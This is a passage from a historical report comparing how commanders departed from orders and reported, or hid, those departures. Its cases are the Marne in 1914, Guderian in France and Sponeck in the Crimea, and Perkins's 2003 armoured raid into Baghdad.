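Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, the supreme command's head of intelligence, arrived by car that afternoon with the written version of the directive. He explained that the order had been given because the German left was stuck and Joffre was probably moving troops from there to Paris by rail. Kuhl realised that he was "confronted with an entirely new situation" and agreed to bring four corps back behind the Marne over the next two days. Hentsch persuaded First Army's staff where the directives of 2 and 4 September had not, because he gave them the reason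 for the order as well as the order itself.

It came too late. Around noon the same day, the IV Reserve Corps had run into the French Sixth Army as it marched out of Paris. In *Military Operations*, the British official history, Edmonds puts the French force at some 70,000 men, with more on the way. The corps commander, Hans von Gronau, attacked at once, which spoiled the surprise Joffre had planned for the next day. Gronau pulled back after dark, and his telephone call reached First Army's headquarters shortly before midnight.

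Kluck decided to turn his whole army round and beat the French Sixth Army on the river Ourcq, north-east of Paris. Two of his corps marched back on 6 September. On the 7th he also called for his last two, the III and IX, which were next to Bülow's right flank. The marches opened a gap about 50 kilometres wide between the two German armies, with little more than cavalry to fill it. The British army began to move slowly into the gap.

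On the morning of 7 September First Army telegraphed Second Army's headquarters, about 55 kilometres from its own, to ask where the III and IX Corps were and how Bülow was doing. The message crossed one from Bülow's headquarters that read "What is your situation?" First Army sent three requests in all and got no answer.

By the next morning Moltke had heard nothing from either army for two days, and he sent Hentsch out again without written orders. The two men spoke alone before Hentsch left, and neither recorded what they said. Hentsch believed he had full authority to order a retreat in Moltke's name. Herwig thinks Moltke probably gave him the power to start a general withdrawal if First Army's position made it necessary, while *Timeline* treats the question as still open. Hentsch told a captain in his car that he wished he had the orders in writing and feared becoming the scapegoat.

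Hentsch reached Bülow on the evening of the 8th. Bülow, who still had no reports from First Army, told him that it was "simply and solely" responsible for the crisis. Hentsch thought First Army was in danger of envelopment and would have to pull back. He stayed the night instead of driving on to see for himself. At 9:02 the next morning, after a pilot reported five enemy columns heading for the gap, Bülow informed his neighbours that Second Army was retreating. He had not consulted Moltke or Kluck. His message reached First Army shortly after one in the afternoon and named the wrong town as his right flank's destination, an error that took another twenty hours to correct.

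At about the same time, Hentsch was telling Kuhl that First Army had to retreat too. Kuhl objected that its attack was fully under way. Hentsch answered that Second Army's retreat could not be changed, and that his instructions held whatever other messages arrived. Kluck was nearby but learned of the visit only after Hentsch had left. He ordered the retreat at two o'clock.

### The supreme command's share

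Between 2 August and 11 September Moltke did not meet any of his right-wing army commanders. Herwig puts the drive from Luxembourg to First Army at 445 kilometres, and *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* puts it at 331. Either distance would have taken most of a day on roads full of supply columns. Some officers suggested moving the headquarters, or at least a small operations staff, forward behind the right wing. Tappen refused, partly on technical grounds.

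Headquarters could telephone the armies on the left and in the centre but reached First and Second Armies through a single wireless set. Bad weather and French jamming interrupted it, and messages often arrived so garbled that operators had to send them three or four times. Kluck adds that local people and German troops kept breaking his telephone cables. His own wireless stations were overloaded. German airmen saw some of the French troops gathering near Paris on 3 and 4 September, but only 29 of 59 reports from First Army's airmen reached Kluck and Kuhl between 1 and 5 September.

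Communication also broke down between Second and Third Armies, for reasons unrelated to Kluck. In the early hours of 4 September Third Army held Reims, which it had taken overnight without firing a shot. Bülow's staff at Second Army did not know this, and at half past six their guns began to shell the city. They fired some 170 rounds and killed 40 civilians before Third Army got a message through.

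The equipment was poor, but Moltke and his staff also made little effort to work around it. Nobody thought of sending important orders by aeroplane, though a pilot could have flown between First and Second Armies in half an hour. Four trains of Bülow's telephone troops sat idle, studying manuals. Joffre also had a headstrong general, but handled him differently. When Charles Lanrezac, the commander of the French Fifth Army, refused an order to attack in late August, Joffre first sent a colonel, as Moltke would have done. When Lanrezac refused again, Joffre drove 189 kilometres to see him, ready to dismiss him on the spot, and Lanrezac attacked.

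Moltke's directives would have been hard to follow even with perfect communications. In his directive of 4 September, he told First and Second Armies to support each other but not how, and told Third Army to be ready to help either of two wings some 300 kilometres apart. Sonnenberger traces some of the confusion to Moltke's earlier habit of leaving Bülow to coordinate the three right-hand armies, which kept asking one another for help without knowing enough to judge the requests.

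### What an earlier report could have changed

Kluck committed two separate faults. He left the flank of the German armies almost unprotected, and he was late in telling his superior, Moltke. If he had reported at dawn on 3 September and then marched on anyway, the flank would have been just as exposed, but Moltke would have had about another day in which to stop him.

That day might have mattered a good deal. If Moltke had received the report on the morning of the 3rd and issued his directive that evening instead of on the 4th, First Army would have had it by the morning of the 4th. Kuhl and Hentsch reckoned that the withdrawal would take two days, so most of First Army could have been behind the Marne when the main French attack began on the 6th. Kluck would then have had little need to move his corps back across two or three rivers during a battle, and the gap might not have opened so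 wide.

All of this assumes that Moltke would have answered, and another general's experience that week gives reason to doubt it. On 4 September Max von Hausen, the commander of Third Army, told headquarters that his exhausted troops would rest the following day, and he repeated this an hour later. That evening he received Moltke's order to advance, and shortly before midnight he reported again that he was going to rest. Moltke raised no objection, although Hausen had reported his plan three times in under seven hours. Hausen's halt left a gap of 30 kilometres between his army and Bülow's and gave the French opposite him a day to prepare.

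An early report from Kluck would have helped Bülow even if Moltke had ignored it. Bülow was planning an envelopment on ground that First Army was already crossing, and with a day's notice he could have chosen another line of advance or asked Kluck to stop short of the Marne. Kluck's silence also damaged Bülow's trust in him, which was harder to repair. By 8 September Bülow regarded Kluck as a "thorn in his side" and had no information that might have changed his opinion. Herwig thinks this resentment affected Bülow's decision to retreat, though that is difficult to prove. Still, a commander whose neighbour has already surprised him once has less reason to count on him in a crisis.

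Much would have gone wrong even if Kluck had reported well. On the right wing, 262 German battalions faced 459 French and British ones, a reversal of the balance in August. First Army had lost more than 20,000 men. Its nearest railhead was 140 kilometres behind it, and over 60 per cent of its supply trucks had broken down. The German attacks further east had stalled, which freed Joffre to move troops by rail. If First Army had obeyed on 3 September, it would have been safer, but the French Fifth Army would probably have escaped over the Marne. According to Weapons and Warfare, Kluck told a journalist in 1918 that the French soldiers were the main reason for the German failure.

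Historians disagree about who lost the battle for Germany. The German official history devotes about fifty pages to Hentsch's mission and presents every German unit as close to a breakthrough when he arrived. Kluck also believed he could have won on the Ourcq on the 9th, though he conceded that he could not have safely exploited the victory once Second Army had withdrawn. Herwig rejects the legend about Hentsch and holds Bülow responsible for starting the retreat. He thinks Second Army could have closed up and stood firm. Other scholars consider Bülow's decision sound because the British were about to come through the gap. The essays on the reverse side of Auftragstaktik criticize Kluck harshly, but they criticize Moltke more for losing control of a forceful subordinate.

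Herwig is convincing about the order of events, because Bülow announced his retreat before Hentsch had reached First Army. His claim that there was still time to wait is less convincing. Bülow did not know how the fight on the Ourcq was going, and a commander with an open flank and no word from his neighbour has to assume the worst. HistoryNet reports that even Tappen, who had predicted victory throughout the campaign, doubted after the war that a success for Kluck on the Ourcq would have decided it. Tappen thought the British would have fought on.

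## Guderian in 1940 and Sponeck in 1941: a hidden departure rewarded and a reported one punished

General Heinz Guderian's tanks had just broken through the French front at Sedan when his superior, General Ewald von Kleist, ordered them to halt. Guderian argued with him on the night of 15 May 1940, bringing up Hentsch's mission as a warning that a nervous headquarters could throw away a victory. Kleist gave way for a day. When the next halt order came, Guderian carried on advancing and hid it from his own side's signals intelligence, yet he kept his command.

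In December 1941 Lieutenant General Hans von Sponeck withdrew from the Kerch peninsula in the Crimea after his army commander twice refused him permission. The commander knew of the withdrawal the same morning, and a court later sentenced Sponeck to death.

Both men served a criminal regime. The Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's armed forces, took part in war crimes, above all on the Eastern Front, where Guderian's troops carried out the order to kill captured Soviet political officers. Sonnenberger rejects treating the generals' quarrels with Hitler over withdrawals as resistance, since these officers regarded obedience to the Nazi government as part of their profession. This report uses their cases only to examine command practice, not to defend the men or their cause.

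### Guderian's advance, 14 to 18 May 1940

Guderian commanded a corps of three armoured divisions in Kleist's panzer group. General Erich von Manstein's plan was to surprise the French by driving through the Ardennes hills and across the river Meuse. Guderian had orders to cross at Sedan and win a bridgehead, a foothold on the far bank that would let the infantry follow. The orders did not cover what to do after an unexpectedly great success, Guderian wrote in his memoirs, *Erinnerungen eines Soldaten* (1960). He had told his divisions that they were going to the English Channel.

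In his memoirs, Guderian left out crimes he had authorised and exaggerated his part in creating the German tank force. But he was surprisingly frank about how he treated his superiors in May 1940, perhaps because events had proved him right.

The first dispute came on the opening night of the campaign. Kleist's headquarters wanted one of the three divisions to turn aside towards Longwy because of a report of French cavalry there. Guderian asked headquarters to drop the idea, moved the division to a parallel road further north and told it to keep going. Headquarters eventually dropped the demand, and the cavalry never came.

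On 14 May, the day after his first troops crossed the Meuse, Guderian turned the whole of two divisions west and left his third to fight for the heights overlooking the bridges. Sonnenberger notes that he did this without Kleist's approval and before the bridgehead was secure.

Kleist's headquarters ordered the halt on the night of the 15th and told Guderian to keep to the bridgehead. Guderian argued with the chief of staff and then several times with Kleist, who finally allowed him another 24 hours to make enough room for the infantry. Sonnenberger writes that Guderian simply ignored the order. Guderian's own account is more detailed and more flattering to him, but even by that account he had permission only to enlarge the bridgehead.

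Guderian went much further on the 16th. At Montcornet he met a general from the neighbouring corps. Kleist had drawn no boundary between them, so the two divided up the roads on the spot and agreed to drive on until the petrol ran out. That evening Guderian radioed Kleist's headquarters to describe the day and say that he intended to continue the pursuit in the morning. He admitted late how far he had gone, but he announced his next move in advance and gave his superiors a night to forbid it, as command by negation requires.

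Early on 17 May, Guderian's superiors ordered him to stop and to meet Kleist at a landing strip at seven. Without a greeting, Kleist accused him of disregarding the intentions of the higher command. Guderian asked to be relieved. Kleist hesitated, then agreed and told him to hand over command to his most senior general.

Guderian radioed the army group, the headquarters above Kleist's, that he would come and report. It told him to stay where he was and sent Colonel General Wilhelm List, who commanded the army following behind. List reinstated him that afternoon. (Sonnenberger says that Kleist changed his mind because of the tactical situation.) List explained that the halt order came from the army high command and had to stand. But he understood Guderian's reasons for going on and let him send strong reconnaissance forces forward, as long as the corps command post stayed where it was and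 remained within reach.

Guderian kept to the last condition literally by leaving the corps command post in the village of Soize. He ran a field telephone cable from it to a second post further forward, from which he led the advance. He writes that he used the cable instead of the radio so that the German high commands' intercept services could not locate him. He sent whole armoured divisions forward as "reconnaissance". By the evening of the 17th they had a bridgehead across the river Oise, and at nine the next morning one reached St Quentin while another crossed the Oise and headed for Péronne.

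Messages sent to Soize could still reach Guderian, but he had kept the high command from learning where he was and what he was doing, and it could hardly stop an advance it did not know about. On 19 May a few French tanks came within two kilometres of his forward post, which had only some light anti-aircraft guns to protect it, and he spent several anxious hours before they turned away. If they had kept coming, his superiors could have lost a corps commander in a wood well ahead of where they expected him to be.

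General Erwin Rommel's 7th Panzer Division, on Guderian's right, escaped its superiors' control without any such trick. Rommel's task was to clear the eastern bank of the Meuse, but on 13 May he decided to cross it. The next day he received orders to reinforce and secure his bridgehead, which a French counterattack could still have destroyed. Instead he attacked for two days, opened a narrow path 120 kilometres long into the French rear and lost communication with his superiors.

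Nothing in Sonnenberger's account suggests that Rommel broke contact on purpose, but his corps commander was no better able to stop or help him than if Rommel had done so deliberately. Dirk Oetting, who wrote a history of Auftragstaktik, thinks Rommel's success justified what he did. Sonnenberger asks how people would judge both generals today if the French had cut their exposed supply lines.

Reporting was still possible in a fast-moving campaign. When German glider troops attacked the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael at the start of the same campaign, the two lieutenants who should have taken charge were missing or out of contact. Sergeant Helmut Wenzel took command and set up a headquarters in a captured machine-gun position. He had his radio operator call the company commander so that he could report when his men had taken their main objectives and find out where the relief force was.

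### Sponeck's withdrawal, 26 to 29 December 1941

By December 1941 the German offensive in the Soviet Union had failed. On the 16th Hitler forbade all withdrawals and threatened to court-martial anyone who disobeyed.

Manstein, the author of the 1940 plan, now commanded the Eleventh Army in the Crimea and was using six of his seven divisions to attack the fortress of Sevastopol. According to *Crisis In The Crimea*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, that left Sponeck's corps to guard about 270 kilometres of coast with one German division and some Romanian brigades. The German division, the 46th, was on the Kerch peninsula at the eastern end of the Crimea. Its only way out by land was the isthmus of Parpach, which was 16 kilometres wide and had the port of Feodosia just to the south.

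Soviet troops began landing around Kerch, at the far end of the peninsula, on 26 December. Sponeck asked to fall back to the isthmus, where one division could hold a much shorter line. Manstein refused, and refused again on the 28th. In *Lost Victories*, he says he refused because a Soviet army established at Kerch would have given him a second front while Sevastopol was still holding out. The 46th Division was also doing well. Manstein says it had eliminated the landings on both sides of the town apart from one small group. *Crisis In The Crimea* says only that it almost wiped out two of the smaller beachheads.

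At four in the morning on 29 December, Soviet sailors landed on the harbour breakwater at Feodosia. Within about two hours nearly 5,000 troops were ashore behind Sponeck's division, and the strongest German unit in the town was an engineer battalion that had stopped there for the night by chance. Sponeck at first planned to seal off the landing and sent for two Romanian brigades. Around daylight he received a false report of another strong landing, north-east of Feodosia, which would have let the enemy close the isthmus. He did not know it was false, and ordered the division to turn round at once and leave the peninsula.

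He then set off by car for a new command post near the isthmus. Breakdowns and air attacks delayed him, and he was out of touch with both his corps and Manstein until mid-afternoon.

Manstein's headquarters heard of the withdrawal by radio at ten. It sent a counter-order immediately, but Sponeck's corps never picked it up. By noon the regiments were marching west. At three Sponeck resumed radio contact and reported that the division would be a third of the way out by nightfall. Manstein replaced him and then, because it was too late to do anything else, told the division to reach the isthmus as fast as it could.

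### Two accounts of the broken link

Sonnenberger reports that Manstein accused Sponeck of deliberately breaking the radio link to avoid receiving another order to hold. Manstein gives a milder account of that morning in *Lost Victories*, where he says that the telephone line was dead and the corps' signallers missed the counter-order.

Eberhard Einbeck, Sponeck's operations officer, later wrote a book about the case and gave technical reasons for the silence. The landing had destroyed the switchboard in Feodosia that the telephone line ran through, bad weather made radio unreliable, and the corps had too few radio sets to keep Sponeck connected while he was on the road.

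Neither man was a neutral witness. Einbeck had taken part in the decision, and Manstein was explaining to post-war readers why he had removed Sponeck. Some details are also uncertain, such as the length of Sponeck's journey, which Einbeck puts at about 100 kilometres and *Crisis In The Crimea* at little more than 30. But Einbeck's explanation is more likely, because Manstein himself confirms that the telephone was out, *Crisis In The Crimea* gives ordinary reasons for Sponeck's delay, and an officer who wanted to avoid an answer would have done better not to report the withdrawal by radio.

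Sponeck may still have done less to report his decision than his defenders suggest. Sonnenberger writes that Sponeck informed Manstein of it, but according to *Crisis In The Crimea*, Manstein learned of it through routine radio traffic. If so, the news reached Manstein without any special effort by Sponeck.

The ten o'clock message was of some use to Manstein, whoever sent it. He could order the Romanians to attack Feodosia with the withdrawal in mind, and he had a record of when Sponeck had acted. But he could not stop the withdrawal, because nobody at the corps was listening. When a superior cannot answer a report, he can adjust to the decision but cannot change it, and at that moment it makes no difference to him whether the link broke by accident or on purpose.

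The missing answer mattered more because this withdrawal was hard to reverse. Only 250 of the division's 1,400 motor vehicles were working, and Sponeck had authorised his troops to destroy whatever they could not move. They marched through rain, then sleet and hard frost. On the 30th Manstein ordered an attack towards Feodosia, but by then the division's remaining trucks and guns had passed through the isthmus and were stuck on narrow, snow-covered roads leading the wrong way. The division lost four-fifths of its trucks, half its signals equipment and about two dozen guns, with hardly any fighting.

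Sponeck could have reduced this risk without giving up his plan. He could have left an officer with a working radio at the old command post until the new one was open, and given that officer authority to halt the division. This would have caused almost no delay. He could also have reported before the regiments moved and asked for an acknowledgement, but that might have taken an hour, and if the report of the second landing had been true, an hour might have been too long.

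### The defence lawyer's three questions

At Sponeck's trial his lawyer argued that an officer was not guilty if he had examined the situation carefully, concluded that his order no longer fitted it, and replaced the order with a decision that served his superior's known intent. Sonnenberger gives the three questions that the lawyer drew from this:

1. What was the situation when Sponeck received the refusal?
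2. How had it changed by the time he decided to depart from the order?
3. Could he assume that his decision fitted his army commander's general plan?

When Manstein refused for the second time, on 28 December, the known landings were all at the far end of the peninsula and the 46th Division was containing them. A few hours later a Soviet force was behind the division, close to its only way out. This changed the situation fundamentally, even without the false report. But it did not completely surprise Manstein, who had already ordered Romanian troops to Feodosia in case the enemy landed there.

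The third question is the hardest. Sponeck's corps was on the peninsula to protect the rear of the army at Sevastopol, and he could reasonably think that a division holding the isthmus would do this better than one trapped beyond it. The 1933 manual also allowed a commander to break off a fight when only that would avoid defeat. But Manstein had refused twice in three days, explaining that he did not want the enemy established at Kerch. His counter-order shows that he had not changed his mind after Feodosia, but Sponeck never received it, and the lawyer's question is about what Sponeck could assume at the time.

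Later events support both men. By the 30th, nearly 20,000 Soviet soldiers were ashore at Feodosia, and the Romanian troops there fled that day when a few Soviet tanks appeared. According to *Crisis In The Crimea*, a quick thrust to the north-east could have closed the isthmus within hours, though the Soviet troops made no such thrust. The Soviet command had also planned a landing on the north side of the isthmus, but bad weather prevented it. Manstein was right that giving up Kerch would be a serious loss, since he needed six German divisions to retake the peninsula in May 1942. Sonnenberger considers Sponeck's decision entirely reasonable from a professional standpoint. That seems fair for the decision to withdraw, though less so for the way he carried it out.

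Guderian does worse on the same questions. His turn west on 14 May is defensible, because nobody had yet forbidden it and his orders did not say what to do after a breakthrough. But List confirmed the halt on the 17th just after discussing the situation with Guderian face to face, and nothing important changed before Guderian advanced. Guderian still disagreed with the order, but disagreement is not a valid reason under the lawyer's second question.

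Guderian's best defence comes under the third question. The whole plan depended on speed, and he had met no objection in March when he told Hitler that he meant to drive on to the Channel. He could also say that List had deliberately given him loosely worded permission, and List may well have guessed how he would use it. But if Guderian had believed that the high command would accept his reading of "reconnaissance", he would not have needed to hide from its intercept service.

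Sonnenberger's own scheme leads to a similar result. Guderian could cite an extraordinary opportunity and Sponeck pointless losses, but under the scheme neither ground justifies a departure if the officer could have consulted his superior in time. Guderian had spoken to two of his superiors that day.

The lawyer's three questions leave out the duty to report, so an officer could pass them all without telling anyone what he had done. A fourth question would be whether he told his superior in time to get an answer. Guderian met that standard with his radio message on the evening of 16 May and deliberately failed it the next day. Sponeck also failed it, though probably not on purpose.

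### The trial

The court gave little weight to any of this. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, presided in place of an experienced army general. Before the hearing he told one of the judges, General Walther von Seydlitz-Kurzbach, that Sponeck would be sentenced to death and then pardoned, but did not tell him the facts of the case. Hitler then reduced the death sentence to six years in prison. Manstein later said that nobody had told him the date of the trial or asked for his assessment of Sponeck's conduct.

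Sonnenberger concludes that the purpose was to enforce Hitler's ban on withdrawals by making an example of Sponeck. There may also have been a personal motive. In 1938 Sponeck was a character witness for General Werner von Fritsch, the head of the army, whom the Nazi leadership was trying to remove with a false accusation. Göring presided at that trial too, and cut Sponeck off when he tried to expose the plot.

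*Crisis In The Crimea* says that Sponeck flagrantly disregarded Hitler's ban. Oetting, whom Sonnenberger follows, found that the ban had not yet reached Sponeck's corps when he made his decision. If so, Sponeck knowingly broke only Manstein's orders.

In July 1944 a group of officers tried to kill Hitler. Sponeck was in prison and could not have taken part, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had him killed in the reprisals.

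Manstein also broke Hitler's ban that week. After calling off the attack on Sevastopol, he pulled his northern front back to better ground, and he writes that Hitler's disapproval mattered little to him compared with his responsibility to his troops. He was not punished. In another passage, which Sonnenberger quotes, he denies that he removed Sponeck for acting on his own authority, saying that he had often acted against Hitler's directives himself and had to allow his subordinates the same right. After the trial, he tried to get Sponeck pardoned.

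### Judging by results

Sonnenberger's finding that success justified everything applies to both generals. Judging officers by results in this way discourages them from reporting departures from orders. Suppose an officer wants to depart from an order and suspects his superior would object. If he reports first, the superior may stop him. If he says nothing and succeeds, superiors who judge by results will forgive him. If he fails, they will blame him whether he reported or not. He gains nothing by reporting and may lose the chance to act. Officers still have a milder incentive of this kind to be less than fully truthful in routine reports.

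On the evening of 16 May, Guderian told his superiors what he meant to do the next day, and by breakfast he had lost his command. He learned from this, and once he was reinstated, he laid the cable to hide his advance from them. The advance succeeded, and by the end of 1941 he commanded a panzer army.

That winter Guderian was open with his superiors again. On 17 December he reported that he would not hold his ground if the enemy threatened to destroy his force. When Hitler's ban on retreat reached him two days later, he told his superiors that he would file it and not pass it on, even at the risk of a court martial. He went to Hitler to argue against the ban and asked for permission to interpret it more flexibly. Hitler refused and dismissed him on 26 December, the day the first Soviet troops landed near Kerch.

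The two generals' cases differ in more than reporting. Guderian was advancing in a campaign that Germany was winning, while Sponeck was retreating in one that had gone wrong. Nobody punished Sponeck for reporting, and he might have fared just as badly if he had kept silent. General Erich Hoepner, who also withdrew his troops against the ban, lost his command and his place in the armed forces. But an officer would not have learned from these cases that an honest report offered any protection.

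Fear of punishment could also produce plain obedience. Sonnenberger points to Field Marshal Friedrich Paulus, who obeyed Hitler and stayed at Stalingrad with his encircled army rather than try to break out. Hitler would probably have thought the ban was working, but such obedience also meant that he could not rely on his generals to act when an order no longer made sense.

Subordinates copy what their superiors get away with. On the night of 19 May, one of Guderian's officers, Lieutenant Colonel Hermann Balck, was holding a bridgehead over the Somme at Péronne. He left before his relief arrived because he did not want to miss the attack on Amiens. When his replacement protested, Balck told him to retake the bridgehead, as Balck had had to take it himself. The French had not noticed that it was empty, and the replacement reoccupied it without a fight. Guderian tells this as an amusing story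 in his memoirs.

To remove the incentive to hide departures from orders, an army would have to punish officers for concealment even when they succeeded, and treat those who failed more leniently if they had reported in time. The Prussian General Staff came close to the first when its history of the war of 1870 criticised Steinmetz for hiding his headquarters. Guderian's superiors restored his freedom of movement on the evening of 19 May and ordered him to head for Amiens. In his memoirs, he does not mention anyone asking how his reconnaissance had reached the Somme.

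## Baghdad, April 2003: a brigade commander tells superiors of a wider plan and stays in the city

On 7 April 2003 Colonel David Perkins led an American armoured brigade further into Baghdad than his corps commander expected. Guderian had also gone further into France than his superiors wanted, but Perkins did not hide where he was. While he still had enough fuel to leave, his division and corps commanders discussed his plan to stay, and they let him carry it out. The US Army now teaches the decision as an example of disciplined initiative.

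### A raid and an order for another

The United States and its allies had invaded Iraq on 20 March to overthrow Saddam Hussein. By 4 April Major General Buford Blount's 3rd Infantry Division held the international airport west of Baghdad and a highway junction south of the city. Perkins commanded Blount's 2nd Brigade, which had two tank battalions and one infantry battalion. Blount reported to Lieutenant General William Wallace, the commander of V Corps.

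The Americans had planned to surround Baghdad and raid it from bases outside, because they feared a long fight in the streets. On 5 April, with Wallace's approval, Blount had Perkins send one tank battalion up Highway 8 into the city and out again to the airport. The battalion's commander, Eric Schwartz, says in the Combat Studies Institute's *Interview with COL Eric Schwartz* (2007) that the raid was meant to find out what the defenders had, destroy what it met and show that American troops were in the capital. He knew they would not stay the night. The battalion fought its way through in two hours and twenty minutes and lost one man killed. Frontline's 2004 interview *Perkins* gives an estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 Iraqi dead.

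Blount and Wallace were pleased, but Perkins was not. The Iraqi information minister announced that the Americans had fled, and many Iraqis believed him. Perkins recalled in *Remembering the 3rd Infantry Division's Thunder Runs* (Garamone, 2004) that even a senior Iraqi officer whom the battalion captured on the road had thought the Americans were a hundred miles to the south. A second raid would also end in withdrawal, and the minister could call that a victory too. Perkins thought the war would be over if his brigade spent one night in the centre of Baghdad.

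On the night of 5 April, Wallace and Blount agreed on another attack. Wallace said in August that the brigade was to go past two big interchanges, turn round and come back out. On the 6th, Blount ordered Perkins to make a limited attack the next morning.

Perkins told Frontline he wanted a plan that met the requirement for a raid but let him "offer options to my higher commanders", including staying overnight. He put it more strongly to Garamone, saying the brigade had planned "to attack into the city and stay in the city". His officers seem to have understood it that way. One tank company's order of 6 April named the city centre as its objective and the fall of the regime as part of its purpose. According to *Thunder Run*, a reporter's history of the attack published by Grove Atlantic, Perkins told his commanders at half past four that afternoon that this was the last big battle and "We've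 got to seal the deal now". Ricky Nussio, the second in command of Schwartz's battalion, recalled in the Combat Studies Institute's *Interview with LTC Ricky Nussio* (2007) that they took extra radios on the 7th because they were going to stay.

Nussio was speaking four years later, when he knew how the battle had ended. The company's order is better evidence because it dates from before the attack. It shows that by 6 April a captain in Perkins's brigade had orders to go further into Baghdad than the corps commander expected anyone to go.

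### What Blount and Wallace knew

The brigade set off through a gap in an Iraqi minefield at about six in the morning. Wallace followed it on Blue Force Tracker, a satellite system that shows friendly vehicles as blue icons on a map. At around seven the tanks reached the interchange where he expected them to turn back, but they turned right, towards the government district.

Wallace said he first learned that the brigade was going all the way in when Blount called to tell him that Perkins had found the resistance weak enough to reach the centre. Wallace could have ordered the brigade back, but he did not question the change. Once the tanks were among the palaces and parade grounds, Blount called again to say that Perkins had ground he could defend and believed he could stay. Wallace asked how the division would keep the road open, bring in supplies and get the wounded out, and he accepted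 the plan.

It is less clear when Blount learned of the turn, though he must have known by the time he called Wallace. When Perkins speaks of offering options to his superiors, he implies that he told Blount something on the 6th, but he doesn't say when or how much. Frontline introduces Perkins's account by saying that he was sent into Baghdad on the 7th to take the city if he could. If so, the turn was part of his orders, which is hard to reconcile with Wallace's memory of a raid that would go in and come out. Both could be true if Blount gave Perkins more freedom than Wallace had heard about.

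News reports from that day don't settle the matter. PBS (2003) called the attack a raid and quoted a Central Command spokesman, who said only that operations create opportunities. It also reported that Blount's operations officer told journalists at ten in the morning that the troops were "the proud owners" of the presidential palace. Neither man said whether the brigade would stay, but they had good reason not to tell the Iraqis.

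### Was it a departure?

When Perkins turned towards the centre, he departed from the task as Wallace understood it. The overnight stay was within his orders, because both of his superiors had agreed to it by nightfall. If Blount had already approved the wider plan on the 6th, Perkins never departed from his own commander's order, and Blount had exceeded Wallace's.

The turn was well within Wallace's intent, which was to make Saddam's government irrelevant so that it would collapse. American tanks outside its ministries were likely to do that faster than tanks on a motorway. But the turn would probably fail the German test of a fundamental change of situation. The raid was still possible and still useful on the morning of the 7th. Perkins had a better idea, and he could reach his superiors by radio. Under American doctrine, the turn would probably count as a "golden opportunity".

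Even so, the American sequence begins with a recommendation to the commander if time permits. There was time here, since Perkins was briefing his officers on the wider plan more than twelve hours before the attack. Either he did not tell Blount about it or Blount did not tell Wallace. The omission did no harm, because Wallace agreed at once. But if Wallace had arranged for aircraft to bomb a ministry in the government district at half past seven, he would have had half an hour to stop them, and he would have had that long only because he happened to be watching his screen.

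Blount's two calls to Wallace were also different kinds of report. In the first, he reported a move already under way, which Wallace could only stop or let continue, as in command by negation. In the second, he made a proposal and gave Wallace time to ask questions. He was proposing the riskier step, staying in the city, because the tanks could still turn round after turning right but would run out of fuel if they stayed too long.

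### The fuel deadline

Before the attack, Perkins had worked out four conditions for staying:

1. The brigade had to fight its way into the city.
2. It had to take ground that it could defend and that Iraqis would recognise as important.
3. It had to open Highway 8 behind it and keep it open.
4. It had to bring in enough fuel and ammunition for the night.

Fuel limited how long Perkins had to meet them. He left the supply trucks behind at first, because the raid on the 5th had shown that they would not survive the gunfire. An Abrams burns about 56 gallons an hour, moving or standing still, so a full load of fuel lasts eight to ten hours. Perkins planned for eight. After four hours of getting in and fighting, he would have four hours' fuel left for getting out, so he had to decide by then, at about ten o'clock, whether to stay.

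By then the tank battalions had met the first two conditions. The third depended on Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Twitty's infantry battalion, which was holding three interchanges on Highway 8 that the Americans called Moe, Larry and Curley. Iraqi soldiers and Syrian volunteers attacked all three from several sides, some in cars packed with explosives.

A missile or rocket also hit the brigade's operations centre, which was coordinating artillery and air support from south of the city. It killed three soldiers and two journalists, wounded 17 people and cut communications. Survivors set up a smaller centre nearby within about an hour. Witnesses put the strike just before seven, but Perkins remembered it at about the fourth hour, after he had begun to save fuel. His deputy, Eric Wesley, told Army Times in 2023 that just before the strike he had been congratulating Perkins by phone on reaching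 all their objectives. That fits a time after seven better, because at seven the second tank battalion was only just turning off the highway. If the earlier time is correct, Perkins already knew about the strike when he decided not to leave.

At about the fourth hour Perkins met his two tank battalion commanders in the city centre, and they told him they could hold it. Twitty thought he could secure the road, and Perkins reckoned he needed a couple more hours, so he postponed the decision. He had the crews park their tanks at the main bridges and junctions and switch off the engines, starting them only to charge the batteries. Every hour with the engines off gave him almost another hour to decide. Two hours of this would have moved his deadline from about ten o'clock to nearly noon.

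Setting a deadline in advance makes a commander stop and check his assumptions, but it is less useful if he can move the deadline whenever he doesn't want to act on it. Perkins had a sound reason to move this one, since it was based on fuel and he had found a way to burn less. But switching off engines did nothing for the infantry at Moe, who by his account had about an hour's ammunition left. He conceded to Frontline that following a decision chart would probably have meant getting out. One of his reasons for staying was that the brigade had already "expended so much capital getting in there", which is a poor argument for taking further risks. His better reason was that a withdrawal would have let the Iraqi government claim it had driven the Americans out, and he had planned the whole attack to prevent that.

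### Help on the road

Harry Hornbuckle, a staff captain, commanded an improvised team of infantry, engineers, mortar crews and headquarters troops at Curley, the southernmost interchange. As the fight entered its fourth hour, Twitty radioed to ask whether he needed help, and Hornbuckle said no. Twitty heard stress in his voice, so he asked Robert Gallagher, the battalion's senior sergeant, who was at Curley too, firing his rifle with a bandaged leg. "We need help, and we need it now", Gallagher replied.

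Hornbuckle probably didn't mean to mislead anyone. He may have thought his team could manage, or known there was little help to send. But if Twitty had relied on Hornbuckle's answer alone, the reinforcements would have come later or not at all. Twitty could check the answer because he knew how the captain normally sounded and had someone else at the interchange to ask.

Twitty asked Perkins for a single platoon from a company that was guarding the brigade's base to the south. The company's commander, Captain Ronny Johnson, had been listening on the radio and offered to bring both his platoons. This would leave the base exposed, and Perkins apparently asked the division for help. Blount sent a cavalry squadron to guard the base. Johnson set out within fifteen minutes. When he reached Curley, one soldier said, everyone there expected to die that day.

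At 10:16 Blount also transferred an infantry battalion from the airport to Perkins to help keep the highway open. Its main body did not reach Curley until four in the afternoon, and its arrival turned the fight there in the Americans' favour. If Blount had not learned until the afternoon that Perkins meant to stay, the battalion would have arrived in the evening.

The defenders ambushed the supply trucks on the way to Curley, killing two soldiers. After the trucks arrived, a rocket-propelled grenade set fire to one carrying ammunition, and the blaze destroyed four more trucks. Johnson led the rest north to Moe at about fifty miles an hour, while the drivers steered with one hand and fired out of the window with the other. Supplies began to reach the tank battalions at dusk, which met the last of Perkins's four conditions.

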